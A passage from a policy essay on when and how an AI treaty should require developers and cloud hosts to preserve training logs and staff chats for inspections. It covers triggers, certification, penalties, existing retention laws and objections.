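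The inspection request reaches the developer's government at hour 0. Officials tell the developer about it at hour 8. The treaty's council approves the inspection at hour 24, and the inspectors enter at hour 48, the latest time the draft by Scher and colleagues would allow. The table shows what survives if the developer stops all deletion at each possible trigger. It uses the same calculation as for a late litigation hold.

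| Trigger | Deletion stops | Oldest surviving chat | Oldest surviving log | Logs of the suspected run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification request | 10 days before hour 0 | 11 days before hour 0 | 40 days before hour 0 | Survive |
| Inspection request | Hour 0 | 24 hours before hour 0 | 30 days before hour 0 | Gone |
| Notice to the developer | Hour 8 | 16 hours before hour 0 | 29 days 16 hours before hour 0 | Gone |
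| Council's approval | Hour 24 | Hour 0 | 29 days before hour 0 | Gone |
| Inspectors' entry | Hour 48 | Hour 24 | 28 days before hour 0 | Gone |

If the duty begins with the council's approval at hour 48 instead of the request at hour 0, only two of the thirty days of logs are lost, but so is every chat message sent before the request. The remaining messages all date from when the government already knew an inspection might be coming, and staff may have been more careful.

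Only the clarification request saves the run's logs, with two days to spare, because the run began 38 days before hour 0. The chats staff exchanged during the run are lost in every row.

The second row is also harder to achieve than it looks. A treaty can say that the duty begins at hour 0, but the deletion continues until someone who can stop it hears about the request. If the developer learns of it at hour 8, the result is the third row. The treaty body should therefore probably send the request to a registered contact at the developer at the same time as it notifies the government. Governments may object to an international body writing directly to their companies. They could instead promise to pass the request on within an hour, but they would then control when the developer receives it.

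### Who has to obey

A treaty binds the state, so a duty on the developer has to come from domestic law. Part 721 of the US chemical weapons regulations already forbids a company to destroy records once a US agency has requested them, but an international request does not trigger that ban. A law implementing an AI treaty could give international requests the same effect. The state would also need to preserve its own records, including its messages to the developer after hour 0, which might be the best evidence of whether officials had encouraged the developer to delete anything.

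Many developers rent computing power from a cloud company, which holds some of the records. OpenAI argued that certain logs of business customers were outside its possession, custody or control, and a developer could easily make a similar argument about records in a rented data centre. The treaty would do better to bind the cloud host directly, so that inspectors don't have to argue about control. A host can stop deleting its customer's files without reading them. If the host and the developer each had to keep the records it held, inspectors could also compare the two sets, much as Belfield wants inspections to agree with usage reports.

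The host may be in a third country. Scher and colleagues considered this problem for research, where a company in one country might hire someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Under their draft, each state is responsible for the part of the activity within its borders. A preservation duty could work the same way, but the state that receives the request would have to tell the others at once. Anyone who could not preserve a record because someone else held it would have to warn the inspectors, as Mark Silvestri should have warned General Motors about the car.

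### Stopping deletion and proving it

Google's experience is the best reason not to leave preservation to employees. The preservation duty should require the developer to turn off automatic deletion centrally and prevent employees from turning it back on.

Speed also matters. Google took about two days to stop deleting the chats of employees under a hold, which is quick for a lawsuit but twice as long as the 24-hour retention window in the example. A developer that waited for a request before working out how to stop its deletion software would probably lose the older chats. This suggests that developers should build and test a way to turn off deletion beforehand.

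The duty can be fairly narrow. Much of the resistance to Judge Wang's order concerned users' deleted conversations, and an inspector looking for a forbidden training run has little use for those. The duty could cover staff messages and records of how the developer used its computers, and extend to users' conversations only if the inspection concerned what the public had done with a model. It should also end on a fixed date after the inspection, because companies that are unsure when a hold ends tend to keep everything.

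Within a day of the request, a named officer of the developer should certify what the developer has done to preserve records. The certificate would list the systems that delete records automatically, when each one stopped, and any still running. That would make it harder to leave something out, as Google did when it described its legal hold to the Justice Department. A person who has to sign a specific statement is more likely to ask the engineers first, and if the statement is false, prosecutors have something definite to charge. The officer should have authority over the systems, because a lawyer who has never seen their settings can sign an inaccurate certificate in good faith.

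Someone outside the company then needs to check. For the chats, an inspector can simply have the developer post a marked message at the start and look for it after 24 hours. If that message is gone, others are too. The same test would take a month for the logs, so the inspector would instead have to examine their deletion settings and the history of changes to those settings. Such a history exposed the executives in the WWE case.

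An inspector can confirm, without opening any files, that the software has stopped deleting them, so this check does not expose the developer's secrets and may be acceptable to a government that would refuse a full search. Scher and colleagues already propose that both sides approve the inspectors for challenge inspections. For reported training runs, they propose supervised access to data and a ban on inspectors removing storage devices. The same inspectors and conditions could be used for preservation checks. In the example, however, the inspectors would not reach the site until hour 48, so a remote check during the first day would be worth negotiating.

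### Penalties for carelessness and for intent

Rule 37(e) requires intent for the most severe sanctions, whereas the ban in Part 721 applies regardless of the company's state of mind. The court experience suggests combining the two, with some penalty for every loss after the trigger and severe penalties only for intentional losses.

A developer that carelessly lost records might pay a fine and the cost of reconstructing them, and the inspectors might receive more time or wider access. Article 101 of the EU AI Act is a precedent for fining carelessness. It lets the European Commission fine a provider of general-purpose AI models that "intentionally or negligently" fails to supply a requested document, up to 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fine does not depend on what the missing document contained.

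Individuals who deliberately destroy evidence should face domestic prosecution, since a fine on the company may cost them nothing. The state would be responsible for a treaty breach if it had ordered or knowingly allowed the deletion.

It is harder to decide what inspectors should conclude from the loss of records. Baker and colleagues mention two ways to treat non-cooperation: as a procedural violation, or as grounds for presuming that the state carried out the forbidden training. The first fits the court experience better as the normal response. Inspectors can establish that deletion continued after hour 0 without guessing what the records contained, while the presumption would require such a guess.

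A wrong guess could be dangerous under the draft treaty. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which include sabotage and military strikes on AI facilities. After Iraq, it would be reckless to let missing records alone lead to Protective Actions. Where there was good evidence of intent, a tribunal might presume a specific fact, as Laster did in Delaware. For example, it might presume that the chips were in use on the days covered by the erased logs.

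### Records that were never kept

In the timeline, the chats from the suspected training run had disappeared within a day of being written, more than three weeks before the first warning. No choice of trigger would have preserved them, or the book datasets that OpenAI deleted long before the Times sued, because a duty that starts at a trigger covers only records that still exist. Preserving such records requires a standing duty, which three recent AI laws impose.

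| Law | Records covered | Retention term |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatically generated logs | At least six months |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical documentation | Ten years after the system goes on the market |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models from outside the EU | Technical documentation, held by the developer's EU representative | Ten years after the model goes on the market |
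| California's SB 53 | Unredacted versions of safety documents published with redactions | Five years |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed in June 2025 | Safety protocol and detailed test results | As long as the developer deploys the model, plus five years |

The EU's six-month rule, in Articles 19 and 26, looks the most useful for an inspection. If a comparable rule had covered the developer in the example, its training logs would have survived even if the preservation duty had been triggered at hour 0. But the EU rule applies to high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and it covers logs of a finished system's operation, not its training. It also covers only logs under the company's control, which leaves room for the familiar dispute over what the company controls. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed its high-risk rules to December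 2027 and August 2028.

The Act's documentation duties last much longer. A provider of a general-purpose model has to describe how it trained and tested the model and keep the description up to date. An inspector could learn from this document what the developer claims to have done, but the raw logs needed to check the claim may no longer exist. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and research on models before they go on the market. A secret training run would probably fall under one of these exemptions.

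California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and lets them redact trade secrets and other sensitive passages. They must keep the redacted text for five years. This is a sensible rule for a regulator who wants to see the full document later, but it requires developers to preserve almost nothing else.

New York's legislature originally went further. The bill it passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, which is close to what an inspector would need to check a safety claim. The state then rewrote the act largely on California's model, and the version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 appears to keep only the five-year rule for redacted material.

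None of these laws requires a developer to keep staff chats, or to suspend deletion when a foreign government asks for an inspection. A treaty could apply their method to a narrow set of training records. A six-month retention period would be more than long enough for the example but would have been far too short for OpenAI's book datasets.

### Three objections

A government may help its developer destroy the records. It may own the project, and it will usually hear about the inspection first. If it also controls the cloud host and the police, there may be nobody inside the country willing to enforce the duty. The analogy with US civil procedure is weakest here, because that system relies on a judge with authority over both sides.

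The duty would still make such destruction riskier, because the state would have to give orders to engineers at the developer and the host, any of whom might talk. The draft treaty offers whistleblowers asylum and cancels confidentiality agreements that would silence them. A developer could also deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's logs with the treaty body. This short code, calculated from a file, reveals nothing useful about the contents but no longer matches if anyone alters the file. Inspectors would know from the fingerprint that a missing log had once existed, but they could not read the log, and a secret project would deposit no fingerprints. Against a determined government with a hidden facility, the duty adds little to what intelligence agencies can find out for themselves.

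A second objection is that a guilty state would rather accept an adverse inference than let inspectors prove a serious breach. The deterrence calculation for lawsuits supports this objection. Suppose a state would lose 100 units, in sanctions and hardware, if inspectors proved a forbidden training run, and 40 if they found that it had destroyed records. If the chance that they detect the destruction is 90 per cent, the state loses 36 units on average by destroying the records, so it destroys them.

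If a finding of destruction also leads to a second, more intrusive inspection, with an even chance of proving the training run by other means, the average penalty for destroying evidence rises to 90 per cent of the sum of 40 and 50, or 81 units. That is more than twice the earlier figure but still less than 100. Raising the fixed penalty for destruction from 40 to above about 61 units would make destroying the evidence worse for the state than keeping it. Governments may be unwilling to impose that much on a state whose main offence nobody has proved, and they might be right, for the reasons that Iraq illustrates.

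So the duty would probably not deter the worst offenders. It would work better on developers that lose records because nobody thought to stop the software from deleting them, a common failure in the court cases. It would also help an innocent state, which needs surviving records to clear itself. An engineer asked to wipe a server has different incentives from the government, because the engineer may face prison for obeying and gains little if the breach stays hidden.

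The remaining objection is that developers would respond to a known trigger by keeping less. If every log on a server might one day have to be preserved for foreign inspectors, a cautious lawyer will recommend deleting logs after a week. Rambus similarly planned its retention policy around litigation. A clearer trigger would make such planning easier, because the developer would know exactly when it had to stop deleting.

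A ban on shortening a retention window after a clarification request would stop only the late and obvious cases. Preventing the rest requires a minimum retention period for certain records. Stored logs are expensive and attractive to thieves, and some contain personal data that privacy laws require companies to delete. Large training runs are relatively rare, so these drawbacks are easier to justify for their records than for everything employees write to each other. Scher and colleagues would already require developers to report runs above a set size in advance, so a minimum retention period could apply to the same runs. If a developer concealed a run, breaking the retention rule would at least be a separate offence, which inspectors might be able to prove without knowing what the run had produced.

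The case for a minimum retention period is more doubtful for staff chats. Keeping them for several months would preserve the kind of candid evidence that Google's opponents valued, but only until employees moved sensitive conversations to phone calls and personal apps. A treaty that required developers to keep training logs but accepted the loss of most older chats would give inspectors less evidence, but governments would be more likely to sign it.
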